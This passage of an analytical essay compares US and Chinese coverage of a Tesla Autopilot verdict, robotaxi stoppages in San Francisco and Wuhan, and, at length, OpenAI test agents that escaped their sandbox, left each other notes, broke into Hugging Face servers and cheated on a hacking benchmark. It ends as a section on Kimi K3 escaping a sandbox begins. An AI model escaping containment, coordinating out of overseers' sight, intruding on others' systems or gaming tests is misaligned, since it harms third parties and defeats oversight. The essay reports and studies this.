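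American outlets disagreed about whom to blame. They argued about Tesla, Musk and lawsuits, and none of the three articles cited here mentions China. The Indiana Lawyer called the verdict a "stunning rebuke" for Musk's company. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article on the consumer site CarComplaints, instead stressed McGee's admissions to the police and mocked the judge for treating warnings in the owner's manual as mere instructions. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* sided firmly against Tesla and reported that a lobbying firm working for the company had links to a donation to the Florida attorney general's fundraising committee.

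In the few available examples, Chinese outlets did not gloat over the American failure. China Daily printed a Reuters report under the headline *Tesla ordered by Florida jury to pay $243 million* (2025). Xinhua's dispatch, carried in The Star's *Tesla loses lawsuit over fatal and deadly self-driving crash in 2019* (2025), opened with growing worries about the technology and possible lawsuits against carmakers "globally", which would include Chinese ones. In July 2026 a technology account on the Chinese portal ifeng retold Electrek's article, including the caution that nobody could tie the donation to Tesla. Its headline, in 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), blamed the death on *zidong jiashi*, "autonomous driving", a term that China's grading system reserves for L3 and above. English-language reports on the Tongling crash made the same mistake. The Star's *Assisted driving tech in focus after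 fatal electric car crash in China* (2025), for example, refers to the SU7's "autonomous driving features". The error makes these systems seem more capable, and more clearly at fault, than they were.

### Blame from a court and from a regulator

The Miami jury had to decide what percentage of the fault was Tesla's, and both sides had to argue in public for the percentage they wanted. MIIT could tell the whole industry to change its advertising, handles and brakes without deciding how much Xiaomi was to blame for the Tongling crash or finding that any company had done wrong. The Chengdu crash is the clearest example, because the authorities blamed only the driver while regulators ordered every carmaker to redesign the part that had trapped him.

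The Chinese approach has obvious advantages for road safety. New rules on driver assistance came out eighteen days after the Tongling crash, whereas the Florida verdict came more than six years after the crash there and did not require Tesla to change any cars. A regulator is also better placed than a jury to weigh the Chamber's point about needless braking, which depends on what happens across millions of journeys. The United States has regulators too, and its federal road-safety agency had already used a 2023 recall to address Autopilot's use on unsuitable roads.

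Courts are better than public pressure at getting information out of an unwilling company. Tesla repeatedly told the plaintiffs that it did not have certain data from the crash. Local 10's *Miami federal jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert, who found the data. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake, but the judge disagreed and in October 2025 sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. Under pressure from an angry public, Xiaomi released driving data within three days, much faster than the court process, but it chose what to release, and no opposing expert has tested the data in public.

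An American engineer trying to learn from the Tongling crash would therefore find a company timeline, some informed guesses in the Chinese press and a recall notice about "extreme scenarios". A Chinese engineer could learn far more about the Key Largo crash, but only after the trial.

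## Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan

Reporters could blame the driver for the deaths in Anhui and Florida, but a robotaxi has no driver. On 20 December 2025, cars belonging to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. The two failures look alike, so comparing them makes it easier to see what newsrooms, companies and officials each added to the story. The comparison is imperfect because San Francisco had a blackout, while nobody has published the cause of the Wuhan stoppage.

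### Why a driverless car stops

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it needs another fallback, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. If the software loses a sensor or a data link, or cannot find a safe way forward, it slows the car and parks it at the roadside. If it cannot reach the roadside, it stops in the lane, switches on the hazard lights and waits for help. Stopping is usually sensible because a driving error at 50 km/h can kill someone, while one stationary car on a city street is a nuisance.

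Robotaxi services depend on few cars stopping at the same time. Suppose that each of 1,000 robotaxis has one random fault a month and stops for ten minutes. On average, fewer than one car will be stationary at any moment, and a small remote team can deal with it. But a power cut or a broken data link affects many cars at once. If ten remote staff need 30 seconds for each request, they can answer 20 requests a minute. If requests jump from 5 to 30 a minute, 100 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the last in the queue will wait another five. These figures are invented, but any remote team can handle only so many requests at once. The waiting cars also block junctions, which delays the crews sent to move them.

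The danger to a passenger also depends on where the car stops. On a city street, other drivers can usually steer around a stationary car, and its passenger can step out onto the pavement. On an elevated ring road, traffic approaches fast from behind and there may be nowhere to walk. A car that stops there as designed may put its passenger in more danger than one that drives slowly to the next exit.

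### San Francisco

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo cars stopped before junctions with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo paused its service while the blackout continued.

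Three days later Waymo explained what had happened in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car also requests a "confirmation check" before it crosses. On the night of the blackout so many cars requested checks that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced the checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo said it was now updating the software to give cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross "more decisively".

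This is the best technical account of either stoppage, but Waymo, the company at fault, wrote it. Waymo said its cars had "successfully traversed" more than 7,000 dark signals, but not how many they got stuck at. It also left out the length of the longest wait and the number of emergency vehicles its cars had delayed. It blamed the gridlock mostly on the scale of the outage.

Some American reporters did much the same at first. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) called Waymo's service a "high-profile victim" of the power cut. Others blamed the company. Ismail (2025) did so in the headline, *Waymos Just Gave Up*. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) described "the night the Waymos went haywire" and asked former industry engineers what had gone wrong. It also cited at least one city official as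 saying that the cars had got in the way of emergency vehicles. A KQED radio discussion the next month divided the blame between PG&E's old equipment and Waymo's new fleet.

The most visible official response was a hearing in San Francisco on 2 March 2026. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that police and other responders had to move the cars themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Fortune quoted her in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Waymo had updated its software by then, but Gioino noted that the United States still had no federal law on autonomous vehicle safety.

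### Wuhan

Wuhan police received the first calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next morning they announced that a suspected system failure had stopped the cars, that nobody was hurt and that the investigation was continuing. The police notice gave the number of cars only as "multiple". The figure that made the failure look serious abroad, at least 100 cars, came from a traffic officer in a video by The Paper, a state-owned outlet. Reuters then quoted it in The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

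The business news site Jiemian found a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car had stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) gives Lu's account of the trip, which should have taken about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer, and after half an hour a recorded voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". Lu could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Apollo Go offered him a free ride, another free trip and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.

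Other passengers had mixed results with the emergency button. One got through to staff in about a dozen seconds and left the car. In an account carried by ifeng, another said the system repeatedly cut him off and he phoned the company more than 20 times before anyone answered. Videos also showed rear-ended cars, and WIRED counted at least three accidents, according to Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (2026).

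Chinese outlets interpreted the stoppage differently. The Paper's industry sources thought a built-in safety check had probably stopped the cars, and called this "a proactive strategy by the system to ensure safety", in the translation by EVMagz (2026). By that account, the cars responded correctly, so there is hardly anyone to blame and little to fix. Wang instead described a fleet that could not handle stress and a company that was slow to respond. Jiemian's experts wanted backup systems, plans for getting passengers out and clearer regulation.

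One of those experts was Zhu Xichan, the Tongji University professor who had criticised Xiaomi's late alert. He suspected that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's central system, and said that cars in this state should pull over. Lu's car left the main carriageway once the emergency system responded, so it could evidently still drive. That fits Zhu's explanation, though one passenger's account cannot confirm it.

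The Paper's sources and Jiemian could both be right. Each car may have followed its safety rule while the fleet failed. The financial site FintecDaily made this argument in September in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) ("Users find they can hail Apollo Go cars in parts of Wuhan"), in a comment added to an article from the newspaper Consumer Daily. It wrote that when a minimal-risk rule stops a whole fleet, the stoppage itself harms the operator and public order.

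This first wave of coverage was frank. Even City News Service, an English-language service for readers in Shanghai, ran the headline *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* and reported that an Apollo Go representative claimed to know nothing of a widespread malfunction. Reporters had passengers, experts and a police officer willing to talk, which they would not have had under the accident routine that Parete described, but they had no explanation from Baidu. Some also got the aftermath wrong. Customer service told Jiemian that operations in Wuhan had resumed, and EVMagz repeated a similar claim, but the service was about to stop for months.

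### Comparisons with the other country

The Paper's sources said that such stoppages were not uncommon in the industry worldwide, and their remarks appeared with San Francisco as the example. Consumer Daily reported that the blackout there had triggered Waymo's "minimal risk strategy", which local rules require of driverless cars. Waymo itself said that its cars should have crossed the junctions where the traffic lights were out, but some did not because too many had requested a check at once. It then changed that procedure. The Chinese retelling presents a design that needed correction as a safety rule that worked, which also makes the San Francisco incident a better excuse for the one in Wuhan.

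The Chinese report mentioned the San Francisco failure only in passing, in a story about something else. Chinese coverage from December would be a better test of how Chinese outlets treat an American failure, because they had no stoppage in Wuhan to explain away then.

Western reports on Wuhan also mentioned San Francisco. Reuters did so at the end, after describing a robotaxi that fell into a construction pit in Chongqing and another that caught fire in Beijing. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) called the American outage "similar, albeit less dramatic". That is a reasonable description of passengers' exposure to fast traffic, but less so of the delay to an ambulance crew stuck behind a Waymo. Semafor's earlier article on Wuhan made the more useful point that a central problem can affect every car in a centrally controlled fleet, and this applies to both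 countries.

American articles from December predate the Wuhan failure, but by May Gioino could use it to attack American policy. Her headline contrasts China, which stopped issuing licences "over a glitch", with America, which cannot keep robotaxis out of active shooter situations. Her examples include a Waymo that blocked ambulances during a shooting in Austin and another that drove through a crime scene in Atlanta.

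Fortune's Chinese edition published a translation three days later. Its headline covered only Apollo Go's failure and the reported suspension of licences. The line underneath said that autonomous cars in the United States kept having problems, and the American examples remained in the text. An editor who wanted to attract patriotic readers could easily have led with them. Consumer Daily listed Chinese failures: Apollo Go cars that stalled and caused a traffic jam in Wuhan in July 2024, and a car from another operator, Hello, that trapped a pedestrian underneath it in December 2025. In these two articles, at least, the long lists of failures are about the writer's own country.

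### The licence freeze

State media's coverage of the government's response was much more muted than the early reporting. On 14 April the ministries of industry, public security and transport met to discuss road tests of autonomous vehicles. Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reported that they had ordered a nationwide self-inspection "in light of recent safety events", but did not mention Baidu or Wuhan. CGTN ran the same text under the same title (2026), with a photograph of a vehicle-testing centre in Guangdong. Readers had to connect the order to Baidu's stalled robotaxis in Wuhan themselves or rely on analysis such as Trivium China's *Regulators tighten up autonomous driving pilots* (2026).

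The ministries, rather than Xinhua, probably left out the names. The Internet Info Agency's (2026) fuller summary of the meeting, which mentions a planned three-tier system for evaluating safety, uses the same vague phrase. Xinhua did not clarify it, although the stoppage had been national news for two weeks.

On 29 April Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing licences for vehicles that drive without human intervention. According to the version of the story in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities. Baidu's Wuhan service was also suspended. The ministries did not answer questions, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, The Standard).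 Gioino and Semafor stated the suspension as fact, while the headline in Fortune's Chinese edition kept a word meaning "reportedly".

The national freeze stopped companies from expanding but not from running their existing services, and Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said theirs were running normally. Safety may not have been the only motive. Regulators had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. Bloomberg wrote that Beijing was weighing safety and public anger about lost jobs against its wish to keep up with the United States.

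Officials finished the industry review in late June and began issuing permits again in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. One of the first permits went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. The freeze was only partly lifted. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) explained that the new permits covered tests but not commercial service without a safety driver, and that each city still had to carry out its own safety review.

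In early July, Wuhan residents started posting videos of Apollo Go cars, some with a safety driver inside. By 3 August people could hail the cars in three districts, ifeng reported. Consumer Daily found that the reopened areas were mostly suburban, and that in one a user could place an order but no car came.

### What Baidu has disclosed

On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. By early September neither the authorities nor Baidu had disclosed a cause, and no explanation appears to have come out since. Later Chinese articles nevertheless refer to a "cloud" failure as if it were established. Apollo Go's customer service blamed the network, and Zhu suspected a communication link, but nobody has released a log or technical report that would establish the cause.

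Baidu later changed its terms of service. On 18 August, Apollo Go's app began showing passengers a notice that the technology was still being tested and that bad outcomes could not be ruled out. The notice lists network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks, which passengers accept by ordering a ride. It does not explain why passengers were stuck on the ring road in March.

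A week later China's legislature began reviewing a draft road safety law that would make manufacturers or importers answer for traffic offences committed while a car was driving itself. A company that said its system was not involved would have to prove it. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), an AI-generated summary, presents the draft as a result of the Wuhan failure, but Consumer Daily placed it in a series of policies going back to 2020. The stoppage may have influenced the text, but work on a national law is unlikely to have begun only in April.

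### California bars Waymo from freeways

MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways from 11 November 2026 over different failures. The order covered both commercial service and driverless testing. Three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) quoted the DMV's complaint about "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures.

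Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt at the construction site and that no car had hit anything. It then paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places it offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). It was the second halt to freeway rides that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The ban does not cover city streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that it will last until Waymo has corrected the problems.

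The DMV announced the ban six days after it took effect, but named the company, the roads and the reason. The Chinese ministries restricted a whole industry and publicly gave none of these details. Their action was also faster and broader than any visible response to the San Francisco blackout, even though American coverage of the blackout was more prominent and Waymo had explained itself within days. A foreign official who judged Beijing's concern about Wuhan by Xinhua's vague phrase "safety events" would have badly underestimated it.

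Comparing two stoppages does not show that quiet coverage leads to strict regulation. Cars stopped on elevated roads at night may have alarmed officials more than cars stopped at junctions during a power cut. Chinese ministries can also freeze licences across the country, while American states issue their own permits. California's freeway ban on Waymo is further evidence against any simple rule, since the state imposed it publicly.

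## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into the systems of another American company, Hugging Face. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and computers to carry out tasks over many steps. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Both companies published long accounts of the failure, so readers can check the news coverage against them. Baidu, by contrast, has not explained why its cars stopped in Wuhan.

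No Chinese company took part in the test or the attack. But when Hugging Face tried to analyse what the agents had done, commercial AI models refused to help, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu). As a result, both American and Chinese newspapers reported an American accident as a story about China.

### The test and the break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well AI can hack. In each task, an agent gets a known flaw in a piece of software and has to turn it into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full abilities, so it ran them with weaker safeguards than the public versions have. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, cut off from everything except an internal store of software packages.

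Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up.

Agents had got around the restrictions before. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs in May began leaving each other notes in the package store, then used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar behaviour in an ExploitGym run, and they decided they did not need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the store and shut it down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and resumed its hacking tests on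 7 July.

The next day an agent started a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. ChinaTalk wrote that OpenAI launched around 1,200 agents, mistaking the number on the board for the number in the test.

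The agents found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and then found flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Some wrote in their reasoning that this was probably unauthorised, but carried on.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Both companies had first thought that the agents were after the answers to the test. Many agents had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, and their messages show that they expected the program to reject it for that reason. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

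### Six weeks of disclosures

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. Neither did OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

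On 19 July OpenAI learned from an alert that agents were breaking into its internal network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July.

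OpenAI deserves credit for moving quickly, but Hugging Face had already gone public and had evidence pointing to OpenAI. OpenAI appears not to have publicly disclosed the May and June escapes until August, when it was already explaining the larger incident. Axios put these missed warnings in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. The three investigators had spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used AI agents to read much of them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

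OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it supplied free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It also set the scope, which excluded the May escapes and the company's own response, and it could remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Even with these limits, outsiders had far more information about this incident than about the Tongling crash or the Wuhan stoppage.

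### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the agents and wanted to use AI to analyse it. It first tried leading models that run on their developers' servers. The analysis required sending the models real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails (filters meant to prevent misuse) blocked the requests because they did not distinguish between a company investigating a break-in and someone planning one.

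GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Hugging Face ran it on its own computers, where no provider could block a request. This also avoided sending an outside provider the passwords that the agents had stolen. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model of this kind ready before an attack, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

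The notice never mentions China or the United States. It calls GLM-5.2 "an open-weight model" and does not name the companies whose models refused. Reporters added the countries of origin. The Fortune article *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) said the model that refused came from a leading American company.

They were correct, and the nationalities were newsworthy because a few days earlier the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model, and Washington was debating whether to ban such models. GLM-5.2 was also an obvious choice for Hugging Face on technical grounds. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, though behind the best American models.

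### Did GLM-5.2 contain the attack?

Containing a break-in means cutting off the intruder's access by closing the security hole, cancelling stolen passwords and rebuilding machines. Investigating it means working out from the logs what the intruder did. The two overlap because defenders need to know which passwords were stolen before they can cancel them.

In its notice, Hugging Face mentions GLM-5.2 only in connection with the log analysis. The company says its own monitoring system, which uses an unnamed language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. It mentions no AI model in its list of emergency repairs.

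A technical timeline that Hugging Face published later in July also supports this. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes passages in which the company describes using open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, to decipher commands that the agents had scrambled. The company was already trying to stop the intrusion when it recovered some of the logs for this work from an outside computer that the agents had used as a base, so at least part of the analysis must have come late.

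The attack may also have faded partly for reasons unrelated to the defence. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but they do not know why.

Hugging Face's staff have nevertheless claimed more for the model than the notice does. Yacine Jernite, who leads its machine-learning work, told CNBC that the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack and was "able to contain it very quickly using this model". Clem Delangue, the chief executive, told Forlini that tools must not refuse to work "in the middle of an active incident". OpenAI's statement of 21 July also credits Hugging Face with having begun "containment and forensic reconstruction with their own open-source models". Jernite and Delangue were in a position to know, but they work for a company whose business depends on open models, and Delangue has campaigned against restricting them.

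The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read both August reports and saw no evidence that open models provided "any significant real-time defense". ChinaTalk, which quotes Patel and Jernite, concludes that Hugging Face mostly used the model to investigate the attack afterwards. That reading fits the documents best. Hugging Face said the analysis took hours instead of days, so staff could have received some results while they were still cancelling passwords. If they did, "helped contain" may be fair. But the evidence does not support the claim in headlines that the model itself stopped the attack.

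### How English-language headlines inflated the story

Those headlines started outside Chinese state media. Forlini's article came out on 20 July, the day before OpenAI's admission. According to its full headline, Hugging Face used a Chinese model "to battle" the attack, and according to the text, the model helped "to detect the attack and understand its scope". The notice supports only the part about scope. Further down, the article correctly describes GLM-5.2 analysing the agents' logs.

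Two days later, the South China Morning Post published Shen (2026), *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony* also said that GLM-5.2 had "contained" an OpenAI model. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), a journal about threats to humanity, credited GLM-5.2 with helping to detect the breach. Aaj News' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, uses "stopping" in its headline and "rein in" in its first sentence, but its second sentence says only that Hugging Face used the model to analyse data.

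Anyone who read the notice could have reported the incident accurately, though a headline about a Chinese model reading log files would have been dull. SC Media, a computer security trade publication, reported that Hugging Face had detected the attack with its own system and used GLM-5.2 to complete the investigation. TechNode (2026), an English-language site about Chinese technology, described the same limited role for the model.

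Reuters presented the episode as a problem for American business because guardrails might drive customers to companies in Beijing. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued against the guardrails themselves. "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security," he wrote, adding that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face had already rejected that conclusion in its notice.

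Sacks was right that the guardrails obstructed the defenders. But a day after Forlini quoted him, OpenAI identified the attacker as its own agents, which had been running without the company's usual protections. OpenAI's technical report later concluded that the guardrails in its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. Some of the industry's caution had also come from Washington. Forlini notes that in June the Trump administration blocked the distribution of two Anthropic models after hearing of a way around the guardrails on one of them. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access through a programme for vetted security teams, a narrower remedy than the one Sacks wanted.

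Other Americans blamed OpenAI or the way companies restrict their models. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the federal anti-hacking law. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) saw the incident as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

Schneier also asked readers to imagine that the agents had run on a Chinese company's model. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote. For five days a Chinese model was a real possibility, because Hugging Face's notice left open whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, and some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If OpenAI had not found the connection, Americans could easily have wrongly suspected China.

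By late August the American headlines were about OpenAI. The Washington Examiner stressed the scale of the attack in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune, in its headline for Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, promised to explain what the company still had not disclosed. Neither these headlines nor the one in Axios mentions China.

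### Chinese state outlets

*Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) appeared in Global Times on 23 July. The article cites Reuters for the verb in its headline, but its own text describes GLM-5.2's role more carefully than several Western reports do: Hugging Face brought the model in "to help with the process and analyze the related data".

The article's slant comes from what the newspaper chose to include. One expert, Chen Jing, says that the incident exposed structural flaws in America's closed approach to AI. Much of the rest is about American plans to restrict Chinese models, and the newspaper cites Americans who support its position. It reports that almost 200 Silicon Valley companies opposed cutting off access, and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, saw nothing to fear from China's open models. It then presents openness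 as the remedy. Liu Dian of Fudan University also calls for the two countries to work together on "risk monitoring and security response". The article therefore criticises Washington and favours cooperating with it, and a reader could take either message from it.

On the same day, the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online published *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (2026) ("Unprecedented case of AI running wild! Chinese-made AI helps settle matters"). The article compares the incident to the film *The Terminator*, but says that this time Chinese AI helped to restore order. It retells both companies' statements fairly closely and ends with an unnamed American internet user who thinks that OpenAI should learn from the open-source spirit of Chinese models.

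Chinese-language state media were no more modest than these two articles for foreign readers, judging by the examples in ChinaTalk. Xinhua wrote that the Zhipu model "saved the day" (救场), and state-led accounts on Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control and Hugging Face seeking Chinese help. But Xinhua also reported a concern that applies to Chinese models as much as to American ones. It quoted Zhang Yue, a computer scientist at Shandong University, who said the critical question was whether people can understand, verify and supervise increasingly autonomous systems.

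Zhang made nearly the same remarks in China Daily on 27 July, where *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem* (Cheng, 2026) said that GLM-5.2 had "helped analyze and contain" the incident. Cheng also claimed that adjustable safety settings let the model distinguish defensive work from malicious requests, but Hugging Face described nothing like this. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a government think tank whom Cheng interviewed, gave a better explanation: Hugging Face controlled the model completely, and no outside policy applied to it. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 has the same freedom. Cheng mentions an OpenAI executive's warning about the security risks of Chinese open models, but only to present it as ironic.

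Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, published a much drier article on 29 August. According to ChinaTalk, it drew heavily on the two investigations and on Western reporting. It reported that OpenAI had called the incident a warning, and noted that no human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It raised the problems of detecting such behaviour in time and stopping groups of agents from making it worse, but proposed no policy.

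The difference from July may come from the newspaper's technical readership, or from the 26 August reports, which gave its writers better material than two short company statements. It does not show that state media as a whole had softened, since a day later a CCTV commentary channel attacked another American AI company, Anthropic, in far more hostile terms.

### Caixin and Zhou Hongyi

The commercial magazine Caixin covered the admission soberly, as a story about OpenAI. But its *OpenAI模型测试时攻击AI社区Hugging Face 智谱开源模型用于修复漏洞* (2026) ("OpenAI models attack AI community Hugging Face during testing; Zhipu open-source model used to fix vulnerabilities") wrongly reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was used in the repairs. Hugging Face said that it had closed the flaws, but not that the model had helped. Caixin has a reputation for care and no obvious reason to flatter Zhipu, so haste explains its error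 at least as well as patriotism does, and the same is true of the errors in the American headlines.

Anquan Neican, a Chinese cybersecurity think tank, went further and concluded that Chinese models are better than American ones at cyber defence. The incident cannot show that, because the American models refused the work. CAISI's assessment suggests that the best American models would have been more capable.

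Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, rejected that conclusion in commentaries on Chinese social media. He said the biggest lesson for China's AI industry was "not simply that domestic models beat American ones" but that banks, hospitals and security teams should have models they can run and control themselves. In an emergency, he argued, they cannot send sensitive data to someone else's server or depend on someone else's rules. Hugging Face had drawn much the same lesson.

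Zhou was more interested in the agents' persistence. A human hacker gets bored or gives up after several hundred failures. An agent, in ChinaTalk's translation, "only needs to never get tired", so ten thousand failed attempts do not matter if the next one works. Zhou thinks AI has changed the effort an attack takes as well as the skill behind it. He wanted firm limits on how long agents can run, how much computing power they can use and what they can reach, and an automatic cut-off when something looks wrong.

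Zhou's company sells security and could turn some of his advice, such as using a dedicated agent to watch the other agents, into a product. His argument still fits what happened at OpenAI, where agents kept working for days on tasks that had no solution. Zhou also asked for stricter disclosure of AI incidents that separates confirmed facts from speculation, because anyone can now use AI to write a technical analysis that looks expert but is wrong.

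### What disclosure achieved

OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their reports in both Chinese and English. Chinese engineers could therefore read in their own language that OpenAI staff had seen agents misbehaving in June and let the test continue, without relying on a WeChat account's summary or a state newspaper's selection.

At least some Chinese specialists used the incident in this way. Huang, whose think tank belongs to the industry ministry MIIT, gave Science and Technology Daily a list of engineering measures: monitoring at machine speed, automatic isolation of suspicious agents, and tight limits on what each agent may do. He also advised treating every agent as a possible insider threat. OpenAI's plans overlap with this list and include better isolated sandboxes, less internet access, and much more computing power for monitoring agents' reasoning. Huang may have borrowed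 from OpenAI or reached the same view independently. Either way, specialists in the two countries were describing the same problem in similar terms while headline writers argued about whose models were better.

It is not known whether any Chinese developer changed its tests as a result. The reports also leave out much that another laboratory would want. OpenAI withheld some details as trade secrets, including most of the agents' raw reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training that made the agents so persistent. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants outside experts to be able to examine training data and run the models involved. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

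In an interview with Patel, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, suggested a more ambitious use for open models. If the United States and China made an agreement on AI, they could jointly train an open model, a kind of "Swiss" AI, and send it into each other's companies to check for problems and report back. Cotra doubts that open models can keep the most advanced systems in check, and her idea would take far more trust than Hugging Face needed. Hugging Face let a Chinese model read its most sensitive logs because the model ran on the company's own machines and could not send anything out. The two governments would also have to trust how the joint model was trained, since it could be built to overlook something.

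## When the failing model is Chinese

On 6 August 2026, sixteen days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the American security start-up Frontier Security reported that a Chinese model had also escaped from a sandbox. The company had been testing Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot released in July. Researchers at two other Chinese developers have described misbehaviour by their own agents, in English and deep inside technical papers. These cases show how newspapers in both countries cover the failures of Chinese models.

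### How Kimi K3 found the answers

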